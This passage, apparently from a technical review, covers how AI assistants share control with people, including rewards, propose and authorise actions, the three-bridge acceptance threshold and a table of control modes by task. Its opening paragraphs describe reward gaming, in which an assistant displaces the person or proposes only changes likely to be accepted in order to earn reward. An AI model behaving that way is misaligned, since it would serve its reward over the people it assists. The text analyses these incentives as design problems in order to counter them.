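A safer way to reduce the noise is to give the assistant the pair's total reward minus an estimate of what the person would have earned alone. The assistant can't change the amount subtracted, so it gains nothing by displacing the person.

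Rewarding accepted suggestions causes a different problem. Benavoli and colleagues describe a strategy of proposing whatever the person is most likely to accept, which they call "corporate" because companies that charge for each use profit from frequent interactions. If the person judges perfectly, any improvement counts as much as the best one under this strategy. The assistant would propose a change that is certain to help by 0.1 over the change in the example, because the person would accept it every time instead of 60% of the time. But proposing the certain change is worth only 0.1, compared with 2.4 for the riskier one.

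### Making "propose" and "respond" actions

Models of decision processes usually go straight from an action to its result. When a person has to approve the action first, the designer can include that step implicitly in the transition probabilities. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) represents the approval step separately. In its model, the assistant can execute an action, advise it, request authorisation for it or stay passive. The person can act, evaluate a proposal, request advice or stay passive.

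A rule then determines what follows from each pair of moves, given who has authority and how attentive the person is. If the assistant advises crossing a bridge and the person agrees, the person carries out the crossing. If the assistant instead requests authorisation and the person agrees, the assistant carries it out. In either case, a refusal returns the decision to the person. If they aren't paying attention, the system can switch to a recovery routine instead of treating their silence as an answer.

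De Peuter and Kaski's assistant could already make suggestions, so the idea isn't entirely new. The new parts are requests from either side and a record of attention and authority that can change during the task.

Shekhar and colleagues illustrate the framework with three bridges. The person would choose a safe one, worth 16.6. A robot acting alone would choose another, worth about 120. The robot can also suggest a third, worth 132 if the person accepts, but if they refuse they take the safe bridge. Advice is therefore better than full autonomy only if the chance of acceptance is at least

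$$\frac{120 - 16.6}{132 - 16.6} \approx 0.90$$

This threshold depends on an unusual scoring method, which calculates the value of full autonomy with the robot's reward and the value of the safe bridge with the person's discount factor of 0.2 instead of the robot's 0.99. If the person's reward and a discount factor of 0.99 apply throughout, the safe bridge is worth 22.9, the robot's choice is worth 84.8, and the threshold falls to about 0.57. With the person's discount factor, the safe bridge is the best of the three options, so the robot should suggest only that. The right advice therefore depends on whether the person's impatience is a mistake or a preference, which the framework can't determine.

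In a simulated grid where nobody could go back across a bridge, the best advice depended on the person's attention. Next to one bridge, the planner suggested crossing only at the two highest of five attention levels, where the person would accept the advice with probability 0.82 or 0.86. At lower levels, it suggested moving left. Attention also affected how reliably the person crossed, so the chance of acceptance may not be the only reason the advice changed.

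Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary decision process can produce the same behaviour and that their version is no easier to solve. Its advantage is that it keeps the model of how people respond in one place, where a designer can change it. The designer still has to supply that model, and the assistant must be able to observe the person's attention.

### Matching control to the task

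The table gives a starting point for each feature of a task. When features conflict, for example when a person has good judgment but little time, the designer has to use the model above to compare the value of acting with the value of advising.

| Feature of the task | Mode of control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The person can easily undo a step | Act, and learn from corrections | In *AssistanceZero*, the assistant cut a simulated person's actions by 27%, and real players praised its response to corrections |
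| Attention is costly and the prior is good | Act without asking | In De Peuter and Kaski's shop, automation from the prior closed 62% of the gap without a single decision from the owner |
| The person judges suggestions reliably | Advise | In the same shop, advice alone closed 97% of the gap |
| A known bias blocks good suggestions | Advise, but act directly where the bias applies | On the day trip, advice with automation took the lead after 8 interactions, and advice alone after 18 |
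| The person may follow only part of a risky plan | Advise only what they can complete | In Dieckow and Murena's two-decision task, suggesting the best plan did harm when people accepted less than half of the advice |
| The person can correct errors that the machine can't | Hand back control whenever they step in | In the SAPS study, this raised success to 77.4%, from 34.5% for the person alone and 8.3% for the model alone |
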